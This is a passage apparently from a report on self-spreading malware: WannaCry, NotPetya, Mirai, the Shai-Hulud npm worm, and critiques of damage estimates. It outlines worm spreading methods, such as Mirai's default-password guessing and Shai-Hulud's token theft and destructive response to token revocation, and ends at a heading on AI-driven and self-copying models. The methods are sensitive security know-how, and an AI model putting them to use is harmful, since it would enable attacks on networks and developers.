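Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain that nobody owned. He often registered such domains to track botnets, so he bought this one and pointed it at a sinkhole. He did not know that WannaCry was programmed to stop if the domain answered. About seven hours after the attack began, the worm stopped encrypting files on new machines and its spread slowed sharply. WannaCry's developers may have added the check to detect analysts' test systems, which often answer every request.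 Because of flaws in the code, Hutchins suspects that WannaCry got out by accident before it was finished.

The patch had been available to every victim for 59 days. Several British hospital organisations had not installed it, and the attack blocked patients' access to care. Jenkins and colleagues explain why administrators hesitate to patch. In one survey, 50 administrators estimated on average that 8.6% of patches fail, and 70% said they would avoid or delay patching if problems arose. Automatic updating had done more for home users than for organisations that wanted to test each patch first.

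NotPetya started from tampered accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian companies used. It spread within networks but not between them over the internet, which was supposed to keep the damage in Ukraine. But multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, and the worm also hit companies in Russia. It showed a ransom message, but paying would not have recovered the files. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, and collected passwords from infected machines, which let it enter computers patched against those exploits.

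### Whether exploits were the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti conclude that elite exploits are the main obstacle to a worm of this kind, and WannaCry is good evidence for this. In February 2017, its North Korean developers had ransomware that could not spread by itself, but four weeks after the EternalBlue exploit leaked, they had a worm. Such an exploit is also harder to obtain than the ransomware. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit, while ransomware comparable to WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000.

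NotPetya is weaker evidence. Its developers began work in December 2016, may have had the exploits before the public leak, and gave the worm a second way to spread. Halstead and Righetti also point out that Russia or North Korea might have had similar exploits already and preferred to save them for spying. Using a published exploit would not have exposed their own. Whether they lacked such exploits or were saving them, good exploits were scarce even for states.

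Exploits like EternalBlue, which gave an attacker full control by itself, have probably become scarcer. An attacker today would probably have to combine three or four exploits to get the same control. One broker's highest advertised price for an exploit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, though the growing value of what attackers can steal may explain part of that increase.

In the early years, authors rarely needed an elite exploit, and only two of the 13 major worms used one. Most authors got in by email, while Slammer and Code Red used exploits that reached fewer machines or gave less control than an elite one. Elite exploits became important once firewalls, patches and mail filters had closed the easier routes.

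It is harder to explain why no amateur used the leak for a major worm. Amateurs had little time, because WannaCry made patching urgent only four weeks after the exploits became public. Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate that WannaCry took at least three person-months of work. Even at the low end of that estimate, a lone author who began on the day of the leak would have finished in July, about two months after WannaCry.

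Lack of skill is another possible reason. Halstead and Righetti and the people they surveyed estimated a roughly 0.1% to 10% chance that individual hackers could build a data-destroying worm from a published exploit. If this is the share of hobbyists who could do it, even the lowest estimate gives 1,000 capable people per million hobbyists, and lack of skill can't explain why none of them did. Halstead and Righetti instead assume that all hobbyists are equally skilled, so either all of them could do it or none could. Under that assumption, probably none could, but hobbyists' abilities surely vary a great deal.

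EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak, combined seven of the NSA's tools, while WannaCry used two. It had no destructive payload, and its unidentified developer shut it down within weeks, after it attracted media attention. Somebody outside the two known state operations may therefore have had enough skill and time, and then become afraid to continue. But nobody knows whether one person or a team wrote EternalRocks.

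### What the evidence can separate

Email worms most likely disappeared because of filters and blocked attachments, since people went on opening what reached them. A scarcity of exploits can't explain the disappearance, because email worms never needed exploits. For network worms, the record after 2004 fits a combination of better defences and scarce exploits. Three of the four later worms had an elite exploit, and those three came from professional criminals or states.

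It is unclear how many amateurs could no longer write a successful worm and how many no longer wanted to. Monthly patches, better mail filters, Windows XP SP2, Jaschan's arrest and the growth of paid crime all came within about two years, so their effects are hard to separate. Many small outbreaks would suggest that amateurs kept trying and failing, while few would suggest that they had lost interest. The list of major worms can't be used to tell which happened, because it includes only worms that caused at least $800 million in damage.

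Mirai is the best evidence that some amateurs were still willing to release self-spreading software. Three young men wrote it, and in 2016 it spread to hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices. Many of these devices still had their factory passwords and did not update automatically, so they lacked the protections that had made Windows PCs much harder to infect.

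## Mirai and the package worms: what follows when the code is published

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who wrote Mirai, were about 20 in 2016. They had a stake in the business around Minecraft, a block-building computer game. De Chant recalls in *Massive 2016 Botnet Attack Traced to Video Game Grudges* that one leading expert had suspected a state was behind the attack.

A Minecraft server with more than a thousand players a day could earn its owner $50,000 a month, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the journalist Brian Krebs's blog. Players soon left if somebody flooded the server with traffic, so owners paid for protection, which Jha and White sold through ProTraf Solutions. Robert Coelho, who worked for a rival firm, said that ProTraf had flooded his customers' servers in 2015 and that many of them then moved to ProTraf. He had told them whom he suspected, but some switched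 anyway because they were losing money. Coelho was a competitor, but De Chant gives much the same motive for Mirai.

Jha had run Minecraft servers as a teenager and had asked on forums how to stop such attacks. He also attacked Rutgers, his own university. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, these attacks, between 2014 and 2016, at times shut down the coursework submission website for days.

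Mirai grew out of code that was already public. White told Krebs that he had written parts of Qbot, an earlier program that infected household devices, including the part that made it spread. He said he had meant it for friends, but published everything because they began reselling it and one threatened to send armed police to his home with a hoax call. In July 2016 Jha, using the name Anna-Senpai, boasted on Hackforums that his new program removed Qbot from devices and kept it out. Other users doubted him until their botnets began to shrink.

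### A list of 62 logins

Mirai needed no exploit, because anyone could look up the factory passwords of the cameras and routers it infected. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), describe how it spread:

1. An infected device tried random internet addresses until another device offered it a login.
2. It tried ten logins, picked at random from a list of 62.
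3. If one worked, it reported the address and the login to a server that the authors ran.
4. A separate program, the *loader*, logged in and installed the version of Mirai that suited the device.
5. Mirai removed rival programs, closed the service it had come in through, and began looking for the next device.

If Mirai was equally likely to try each login on the list, a device that used one of them had a 16% chance of infection per visit and would take about six visits to infect, on average. Restarting the device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the next visit could infect it again.

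The team monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months to follow the outbreak. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because its code took a shortcut and put the target address where other programs put a random number. About 86 such probes would have appeared by chance in the whole period, but the monitors recorded 116 billion. These came from 55.4 million addresses, although no more than about 600,000 devices were ever infected at once. The team therefore counted the devices active at the start of each hour, which avoided the kind of inflated figure that news reports had given for the Mariposa botnet. It also set up decoy devices to collect copies of Mirai, and a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received.

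Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. It had infected 834 devices within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. A single computer had searched the internet for two hours just beforehand, so its creators probably started with a list of victims. Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but growth must have slowed, because at that rate the botnet would have grown from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in a little over three hours.

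"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" suggests that Mirai may have spread more slowly than Code Red because the infected devices were weak, guessing passwords often failed, and the loader was a bottleneck. The loader would best explain the slowdown, since a single loader can install only so many copies an hour, however many devices are searching for victims. Mirai's developers later added passwords to the list, which suggests that it may also have been running short of targets. The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, with over 40% of them in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

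### The release of the code and the attack on Dyn

The three men used Mirai themselves and rented out parts of it. In mid-September 2016 it attacked OVH, a French hosting company that hosted Minecraft servers. OVH measured a peak of about 1,000 gigabits a second. On 21 September Mirai hit Krebs's blog with 623 gigabits a second, 35 times the average attack on the site since 2012. The blog was offline for nearly four days. Jha told a friend that a customer had paid for the attack.

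KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that the FBI had questioned Jha and White soon after Mirai appeared. On 30 September Jha published the code on Hackforums and announced he was retiring. He and his partners wanted to distance themselves from Mirai, and once anyone could download it, finding a copy on someone's computer would prove much less.

Three weeks later, on 21 October, a botnet running a variant of Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that translated the names of websites into the numeric addresses computers use. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter were running normally, but many people's computers could not find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Minor Behind 2016 PlayStation DDoS Attacks* says the affected sites were unreachable or only intermittently reachable for several hours. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* puts the traffic at about 1,000 gigabits a second.

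The botnet's orders suggest that this attack had a smaller aim than the internet as a whole, which the press described as the target. The botnet received 23 orders between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most were for 25-second bursts, and the last two were for one hour and five hours. The Dyn machines they targeted all handled addresses for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox and other gaming services that day. Bursztein, one of the researchers on the Mirai study, calls the famous websites collateral damage in "a war between gamers" (*Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*).

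A guilty plea later confirmed most of this. Dark Reading's *Juvenile Pleads Guilty to 2016 DNS Attack* (2020) reports that the attacker was under 18 at the time and was targeting the PlayStation network. According to the plea, the attacker built the botnet in September and October 2016. The code was not published until September 30, so the attacker must either have started immediately or already had a copy.

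### Dozens of copies

By February 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 sets of command servers with nothing in common. Bursztein points out that some sets kept attacking the same Minecraft servers, so there were probably fewer than 33 operators. The operators also attacked each other. When the team grouped the command servers by the orders they sent, 26 of the 93 groups had been attacked by a Mirai botnet.

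The copycats did not have to improve the code to build a large botnet. Of 33 botnets, the one that attacked Dyn was the largest, judging by how often its devices looked up their command servers through one big American internet provider, yet its code showed no sign of further development. Another operator kept adding passwords, and that botnet ranked 19th.

One change did matter a great deal. In late November a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, released a variant with an exploit for the system that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers remotely. Infections rose to the peak of about 600,000, but the variant was faulty and knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. Kaye told a German court that he had only wanted to control them unnoticed. This is believable, because a crashed router is useless to a botnet. Blaster and Sasser had crashed Windows PCs in much the same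 way.

Kaye also admitted that an internet provider in Liberia had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitor Lonestar, which suffered 616 attacks, more than any other Mirai victim. Police arrested him in February 2017, and the German court gave him a suspended sentence of a year and a half.

Deutsche Telekom could update its routers remotely and soon did. By the end of February, only about 100,000 devices were infected worldwide. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network had fallen by 98.5% from about 39,000. This suggests that some providers had stepped in, since so many owners are unlikely to have changed their cameras' passwords in five months.

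### Probation, and work for the FBI

Jha soon came out of retirement. Between December 2016 and February 2017, he and Norman infected over 100,000 devices, mostly home routers in the United States, with other software and used them to fake clicks on advertisements. This fraud was less noticeable than flooding websites, and its victims had less reason to go to the police.

Krebs named Jha and White in January 2017, after months of work. One clue was that Jha's online profile and a post by Anna-Senpai listed almost the same programming languages. The three men pleaded guilty that December. In September 2018 a court in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*.

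Prosecutors had asked for leniency because the men had helped the FBI extensively. They contributed to its takeover of the Kelihos botnet in 2017, and Packet Storm's *Mirai Botnet Creators Praised For Helping FBI Wont Serve Prison Time* adds that they assisted researchers investigating a possible state attack. Their sentence also required them to keep cooperating. David Smith also worked for the FBI after releasing Melissa, but he still went to prison for 20 months.

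A separate court ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million and spend six months confined to his home for the attacks on Rutgers University, KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports. The payment was nearly 70 times what he owed for his part in Mirai.

Mild punishments did not always keep young hackers away from botnets. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) describes the indictment of two men for building and selling botnets of household devices. One of them had taken part in the hack of the British telecoms company TalkTalk when he was 15 and received 50 hours of community service for it.

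### The device botnets of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the servers and domains behind four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the botnets had taken over more than three million routers, cameras and similar devices and had repeatedly broken the record for the largest flood of traffic. That number of devices is five times what Mirai controlled at its peak, though the figures are not quite comparable because the newer one is a total for four botnets over their lifetimes.

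Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru, infected over a million devices. Many of them, such as digital photo frames, were behind firewalls meant to block outsiders. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf DDoS Botnet Operator Arrested in Canada Over DDoS-for-Hire Attacks* (2026) reports that Kimwolf attacked Android devices with an exposed debugging service. In 1988, the Morris worm had also got in through a debugging option.

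US prosecutors have charged Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, with helping to run Kimwolf and selling attacks to customers. Canadian police arrested him on 20 May 2026, and he faces up to ten years in prison if an American court convicts him. According to TechNadu's *Canadian Administrator Arrested Following KimWolf DDoS Botnet Takedown*, prosecutors say the botnet received over 25,000 orders to attack and cost several victims more than $1 million. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which had named Butler in February, writes that he did little to separate his criminal identity from his real one. If the charges are right, a young man who hid his identity poorly helped run one of the largest botnets on record, much as with Mirai in 2016.

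### Worms in package registries

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download *packages* of ready-made code from a *registry*, a public library to which anyone can contribute. npm is a registry for JavaScript code. A package usually depends on others, and a single command downloads them all and can run code from them during installation.

A package's maintainer can publish a new version with a *publishing token*, a string of characters that works like a password. Many maintainers keep their tokens on their own computers or in automated systems that build and release their programs. Anyone who copies the token can publish in the maintainer's name.

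Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, spread through packages that developers install. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* explains that it stole a token, listed every package the token could change, added itself to each of them and published the results as new versions. When other developers installed one of these versions, the worm looked for their tokens. Unlike email worms, Shai-Hulud did not have to trick anyone, because it ran as part of an installation that a developer had asked for or that a machine carried out unattended.

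| Date | npm packages affected | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Almost 500 | Unconfirmed |
| 22 April 2026 | A tool for the password manager Bitwarden | TeamPCP |
| 29 April 2026 | 4, from the software company SAP | Probably TeamPCP |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 | TeamPCP |
| 12 May 2026 | *The code is published* | People claiming to belong to TeamPCP |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | TeamPCP, though copycats already existed |
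| 1 June 2026 | At least 32, from Red Hat | Uncertain |
| August 2026 | At least 868 | Copycats |

The November wave put stolen passwords and tokens on public pages of GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code, so anyone could use them, not just the worm's author. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports that the wave exposed more than 26,000 collections of code in under a day.

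In the attack of 11 May, the attackers tricked the automated release system of TanStack, a popular set of web programming tools, into running their code without first stealing a token. In six minutes the system published 84 infected versions of 42 packages. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, these were the first infected npm packages to carry a valid certificate of origin at this level. The certificate correctly identified TanStack's own system as the builder, but could not show that the system had been running the attackers' code. The worm then spread to packages from other organisations, including the AI company Mistral.

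This version also checked once a minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner had cancelled it, which is the obvious response to a theft, the worm deleted the owner's files. Victims therefore had to remove the worm before cancelling the token. Uninstalling the infected package did not fully remove it, because the worm had also hidden in the settings of programming tools, including the AI assistant Claude Code.

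### TeamPCP

TeamPCP claimed the May attack, and Akamai also holds the group responsible for breaking into the security tool Trivy in March 2026. The ransomware group Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Akamai describes an eight-month campaign, which would make TeamPCP responsible for the first Shai-Hulud as well. The evidence for the group's role in the spring 2026 attacks is much stronger, because the April and May versions share an unusual home-made way of scrambling text. In November 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz had not confirmed that the first two waves came from the same people.

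None of this shows whether TeamPCP is a few friends, like the people who wrote Mirai, or something more organised. Its partnership with Vect and the worm's search for bitcoin wallets both suggest that its members want money.

TeamPCP published the code the day after its biggest success until then. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes the group as saying it was "open sourcing the carnage", and it invited others to adapt the code. The code included advice to replace the encryption key, because otherwise only TeamPCP could read what future users stole. Jha had wanted to distance himself from Mirai, whereas TeamPCP seems to have wanted others to join in. Both releases made later attacks harder for investigators to attribute, and Unit 42 warns against blaming TeamPCP for an attack just because it uses this code.

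### Comparing the two releases

| | Mirai | Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|
| First outbreak to publication | 2 months | 8 months |
| Publication to a major attack with a variant | 21 days | 20 days |
| Largest outbreak before publication | 200,000–300,000 devices | Almost 500 packages |
| Largest outbreak afterwards | About 600,000 devices | At least 868 packages |

The match between 21 and 20 days is partly luck. The Dyn attacker may have had Mirai early, TeamPCP may have carried out the June attack on Red Hat's packages, and Unit 42 had seen smaller copycats before then. Still, a few weeks were evidently enough to mount an attack with the published code. The published worms were ready to use, whereas WannaCry's developers had to build theirs around a published exploit.

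People who reused Mirai's code probably did more harm with it than its authors did. The authors attacked OVH, Krebs and Rutgers. Other people's versions cut off much of the web for several hours, took 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline and attacked Lonestar for months. Some of these attacks might have happened even if the code had not been published, because the authors were already renting Mirai out and customers could have ordered them. But the Deutsche Telekom outage came from an exploit that Kaye had added, which he could hardly have done with a botnet he only rented.

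The 33 botnets competed for the same cameras and routers, though, and removed each other from them, so they did not do 33 times the damage of one. Publishing the code let many more people run a botnet, but it did not add devices with factory passwords. The total number of infected devices rose substantially only when Kaye's exploit gave access to a new group of routers.

It is too early to say what will follow from the publication of Shai-Hulud's code. The August wave, called ChainDrop, affected more packages than any earlier wave in the table (the 1,300 in TechRadar's headline is the number of versions, not packages). Those packages are downloaded two billion times a month in total, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and only some of the available versions were infected. TeamPCP's own waves had already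 exposed so many passwords that later thefts may be hard to trace to a particular release.

Publication also helped defenders a little. Antonakakis and colleagues used Mirai's code to work out how to measure it. They could probably have done so without the code, since researchers had analyzed Code Red, Slammer and Conficker with no help from the people who wrote them.

After 2016, Bursztein advised manufacturers to eliminate default passwords, install updates automatically and limit the rate of login attempts. Many appear to have done too little, given that the Kimwolf botnet contained a million devices, and Censys describes a decade of "structural neglect". Manufacturers often have no way to access a camera after selling it, and an owner whose camera still works may never notice that it is being used in an attack.

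A registry is in a better position, because it can delete an infected version for everybody at once, much as IBM could trap the Christmas Tree program on its own network. When the November wave hit, npm already planned to cancel its older type of publishing token within weeks. Charlie Eriksen, who discovered the wave, thought this and related measures would have limited it significantly. They would have done less against later attacks. In the TanStack attack, the worm took short-lived credentials from the memory of the running release system. In August the attackers took over one maintainer's GitHub account, put the worm into the projects' code and released new versions from there.

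## How much damage the releases caused

Some effects of a worm can be counted roughly, such as the machines it infected, the hours a service was down, and the messages that reached a mail server. ILOVEYOU infected at least half a million machines, and Slammer at least 75,000. Estimating the total damage in dollars requires further assumptions about how much working time each infection took up, what that time was worth, and whether missed sales were lost or only delayed.

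The infected organisation bears the *direct costs*, such as repairs, idle staff and missed sales. Its customers and suppliers bear the *indirect costs*, as when a shop gets no deliveries because its shipping company's computers are down. Published totals for worms by lone authors rarely separate the two.

### The best-known totals

| Worm | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | $100,000 | $10 million |
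| Melissa (1999) | $80 million | Over $1 billion |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | "Hundreds of millions" | $9 billion |
| Sobig (2003) | $500 million | $41 billion |
| Mydoom (2004) | $4 billion | $76 billion |

GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) reports the range for the Morris worm, but the estimate came from a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet. Two government laboratories put their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. The bottom of the range must be too low, since these two losses together exceed it. *The NSA versus Morris* (Botezatu, 2008) gives a higher range, $10 million to $100 million, and cites GAO for it.

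The $80 million figure for Melissa comes from David Smith's plea agreement, in which he accepted that he had caused more than that amount of damage. The figure was negotiated rather than measured, but it is better sourced than the $1 billion figure, which Halstead and Righetti trace to a 2012 article that gives no source or calculation. CERT counted at least 100,000 infected machines, so $80 million works out to at most $800 per machine and $1 billion to at most $10,000.

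Estimates of the damage from Sobig differed sixtyfold within a single hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003). One member of Congress said Sobig.F, the last version, had done over $500 million in damage. Another said Sobig had cost at least $3 billion, and a third said almost $30 billion. ILOVEYOU cost "hundreds of millions" according to a magazine article added to the record, but an internet company's vice president testified that it cost $9 billion. The member who gave the $30 billion figure also said that viruses had done nearly $50 million of damage in the United States in 2002, while a colleague thought American companies had spent over $12 billion on them that year.

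*Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, by CERT's director, attributes the $500 million figure to Business Week and other media. That figure covered lost productivity, wasted hours, lost sales and extra bandwidth. The $30 billion figure matches an estimate of $29.7 billion by mi2g, a London consultancy. *Virus Damage Worst on Record for August* (Gaudin, 2003) had reported that estimate two months before the hearing.

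### How mi2g arrived at its figures

Many of the largest damage totals from before 2005 come from mi2g. The company told Loose Wire Blog that its model was inspired by its work for insurers at Lloyd's of London and counted overtime, outside help, lost business, clogged bandwidth and other costs. The model combined sample data on these costs with an estimate of how many machines a worm had infected. This approach is reasonable in outline, and mi2g said most malicious programs never caused even $1 million of damage. But the model was secret, so nobody outside the company could check the samples or the machine counts.

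mi2g's estimates of the damage from Sobig rose quickly. On 26 August 2003, the total was $5.59 billion, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sobig Damage Estimated at $5.59 Billion* (2003). Two days later it was $7.05 billion, although Redmond Channel Partner's *Sobig Damage Estimate Increased* (2003) notes that some other firms thought the worm was slowing down. By 2 September it was $29.7 billion, more than five times the figure a week earlier. The following February, The Irish Times' *Hackers are still wreaking havoc with MyDoom virus* gave mi2g's range as $33.6 billion to $41.1 billion.

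Mydoom's total grew in the same way, from $38.5 billion a week after the worm appeared to between $61.8 billion and $75.6 billion later in February 2004. A breakdown in The Register put the damage at $10.3 billion to $12.7 billion in Britain and less than $1 billion in Germany. Germany had the larger economy, so it is hard to see why Britain would have lost more than ten times as much. One possible reason is that the London firm behind the estimates had more data from British companies. iTnews' *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage* reports a much lower worldwide total from a rival firm, Computer Economics.

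Vmyths' *Absurd MyDoom damage values* (2004), an alert from a website that attacked virus scares, pointed out that mi2g's $38.5 billion estimate for MyDoom was 40% of the damage to New York City on 11 September 2001. Antivirus companies also accused mi2g of exaggerating, according to Techdirt's *More Virus Industry Overhype On Damage Numbers* (2004), which calls such criticism almost unheard of in the industry. A year later, Vmyths objected to mi2g's estimate of all digital damage in 2004, which Information Security News reproduced as $456,134,500,000 to $557,497,700,000. The two figures are about $100 billion apart, but mi2g gave each to the nearest $100,000.

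The company mi2g also had a motive to exaggerate. Gallaher and colleagues, whom Halstead and Righetti cite, argue that high figures brought it attention from the media and customers.

The trend in mi2g's estimates also looks wrong. This weakens Redmond Channel Partner's defence of them, which was that mi2g produced them consistently, so readers could compare outbreaks even if every figure was too high. By mi2g's data, the damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in a yearly survey of American organisations by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute rose 1.6-fold. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if the 1999 total was right and damage then grew as in the survey, the 2003 total would be $4 billion instead of $120 billion. They would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were ten or more times too high.

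Later lists have repeated the high figures. Mydoom's $67 billion comes from Johansmeyer's list of major outbreaks, which uses the higher figure where sources disagree. This made sense because he wanted to show that even on the highest estimates, cyberattacks cost less than many people claim.

### NotPetya as a yardstick

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) examines the losses of companies hit by the worm and of their customers. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, so the case isn't evidence of what lone authors wanted, but it gives an idea of what an outbreak costs when a worm destroys data.

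To estimate the direct costs, the three economists searched American financial filings and over 4,500 newspaper articles for listed companies that NotPetya had hit. The eight they found with usable data had reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. The drug company Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million.

Customers' losses were harder to measure, because a company's profits can fall for many reasons. The team used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers of the eight companies. It compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. Take two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships its goods with Maersk while the other uses a shipping company that NotPetya missed. The effect of the attack is then

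(change in profit of Maersk's customer) − (change in profit of the other manufacturer)

from the years before the attack to the years after it. Anything that affects both manufacturers equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets compared with the other companies, about a quarter of a typical company's profit. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that this cost the customers $7.3 billion, or about $31 million each. That is four times the direct losses and brings the total to $9.1 billion.

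The pattern of losses fits the explanation that missing deliveries caused them. Customers lost profit only if they had fewer than five suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit. The eight companies' own suppliers, which could sell to someone else, had no significant losses. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. Even if chance is the only source of error, the true drop could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.5% of assets.

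The total may overstate the world's losses. If Maersk's customers switched to another shipping company, that company's gain offset part of Maersk's loss. Some sales were only delayed, such as €35 million worth at the skincare company Beiersdorf. The companies in the comparison group may also have won business from the affected ones, which would widen the gap between the two groups without any loss to the whole economy.

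The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti get about $17 billion when they adjust for Ukraine. Another method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives only $2.6 billion. They settle on roughly $10 billion, or about $17,000 per infected machine. Dollar figures also understate the harm in Ukraine, where incomes were much lower than in the other affected countries, so the same loss hurt more.

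By this measure, mi2g's figures for Mydoom are not believable. Even the first, $38.5 billion, works out to $77,000 per machine for about 500,000 infected machines. That is more than four times NotPetya's cost per machine, although NotPetya wiped disks and Mydoom mostly sent mail and opened a backdoor. NotPetya also caused large indirect losses because many of the companies it hit could not operate normally for three to four weeks, so those losses are a poor guide to the damage from email worms.

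The usual estimate of WannaCry's damage, about $4 billion, also appears in Columbia SIPA (2022). Halstead and Righetti trace this figure to an insurance analytics company but could not find the calculation behind it. They estimate the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion.

### A rough estimate for Mydoom

The simplest way to estimate Mydoom's cost is to multiply the number of infected machines by the hours of work lost on each and the cost of each lost hour. Estimates of the number infected range from 200,000 to 500,000. The hours and hourly costs in this table are assumptions.

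| Machines | Hours lost per machine | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 4 | $30 | $30 million |
| 500,000 | 4 | $30 | $60 million |
| 500,000 | 12 | $30 | $180 million |
| 500,000 | 12 | $50 | $300 million |

The total rises tenfold, although no single input changes by more than a factor of three. The number of hours makes the biggest difference, and there is little evidence about it. In an Australian survey that Pethia cited to Congress, a third of the organisations hit by viruses or worms recovered in less than a day, 30% took up to a week, and the rest took longer.

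Mydoom also wasted the time of people whose computers it never infected. Deleting the about 100 million messages it generated on its first day, at ten seconds each, would have taken 278,000 hours and cost $8 million to $14 million. Two weeks at that rate would add $120 million to $190 million, though filters removed many messages before anyone saw them.

Lost sales and overloaded mail servers would add more, so a total of several hundred million dollars is plausible, but tens of billions is not. At $50 an hour, a loss of $38.5 billion would mean 1,540 hours of work for every infected machine, or almost nine months of full-time work. Even Computer Economics' estimate of $4 billion would mean four weeks per machine. *MyDoom Leads Damaging January Attacks* (Gaudin, 2004) gives the damage as $38.5 million. This is presumably a misprint for $38.5 billion, though the lower figure may well be closer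 to the actual damage.

### Harm to people

Worms released by individuals or unknown authors sometimes disrupted emergency services, such as the emergency call centre that Slammer hit and the coastguard that Sasser hit. Staff at both could keep working, but more slowly. The disruptions to cash machines and air travel were mainly inconvenient.

The two state-run worms of 2017 did more harm to hospitals. WannaCry blocked some British patients' access to care. NotPetya encrypted almost all the Windows computers in a group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every Windows computer in an American hospital network. It also cut off a dictation service that hospitals used for their records, and left Merck unable to supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. There is less evidence of harm to rail travel. Crosignani and colleagues mention the German railway company Deutsche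 Bahn only among companies that NotPetya reportedly hit much less severely than the eight main victims.

The official inquiries and technical studies of these outbreaks do not report any deaths. In 2003 the chairman of the House committee said it was only a matter of time before worms did more than financial harm, which suggests he knew of no case where they had. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody died, because most investigators counted machines and money and did not follow patients. A late ambulance or a cancelled operation can harm someone without anybody connecting it to a worm. The cost to hospitals is also unclear. One estimate of what WannaCry cost the English health service is £5.9 million, which covers only hospitals and specialist clinics, and another is £92 million.

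### How much worse it could have been

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have done roughly $100 billion of damage in 2017. That is far below the $3.9 trillion given by simple extrapolation from WannaCry's growth. Its infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before Marcus Hutchins triggered the kill switch, and another 13 hours at that rate would have infected all 400 million vulnerable machines. The extrapolation is too high because growth slows as targets run out and as people hear of the attack and disconnect their computers. The damage per machine also falls, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work.

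In another estimate, Halstead and Righetti assume that a worldwide NotPetya would have destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, the share that a Ukrainian official reported for Ukraine. At $500 per replacement, they put the cost at $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion. They rely more on scenarios from Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts the files on roughly 30 million to 73 million computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. That is about $2,700 per computer, far below their own per-computer figure for NotPetya.

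The same $2,700 per computer gives a rough upper limit on the damage from a worm by a lone author. If Blaster had encrypted the files on all eight million computers that Microsoft said its tool had helped clean, the loss at that rate would have been about $22 billion. The actual loss would probably have been lower, since many victims were home users and companies depended less on computers in 2003 than in the Lloyd's scenarios.

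These releases can therefore look like costly nuisances. Most victims were working again within days, and a large company could survive even severe destruction. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, and its shipping volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the remaining 80% by hand.

The low losses also depended on what programmers chose to put in their worms. Pethia told Congress in 2003 that few worms and viruses had done more than spread. Experts told GAO in 1989 that a slightly altered Morris worm could have erased files, or secretly changed them for weeks before anyone noticed. Secret changes might have been worse, because backups made in the meantime would have contained the altered data.

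Most of these worms were a costly nuisance, but they could have done much more damage. A destructive payload could have raised the cost of the largest outbreaks from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions or perhaps tens of billions. At least one worm, the 2001 email worm SirCam, contained code to delete all the files on a computer under certain conditions and to fill up its disk. According to Halstead and Righetti, a bug kept this code from working in practice.

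## Tests of AI-driven worms and self-copying models

From the Morris worm to WannaCry, programmers chose how a worm would enter machines before releasing it, and defenders could stop it by blocking those few ways in. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether an AI model could find new ways in while a worm spreads, and whether a model could spread by copying itself.

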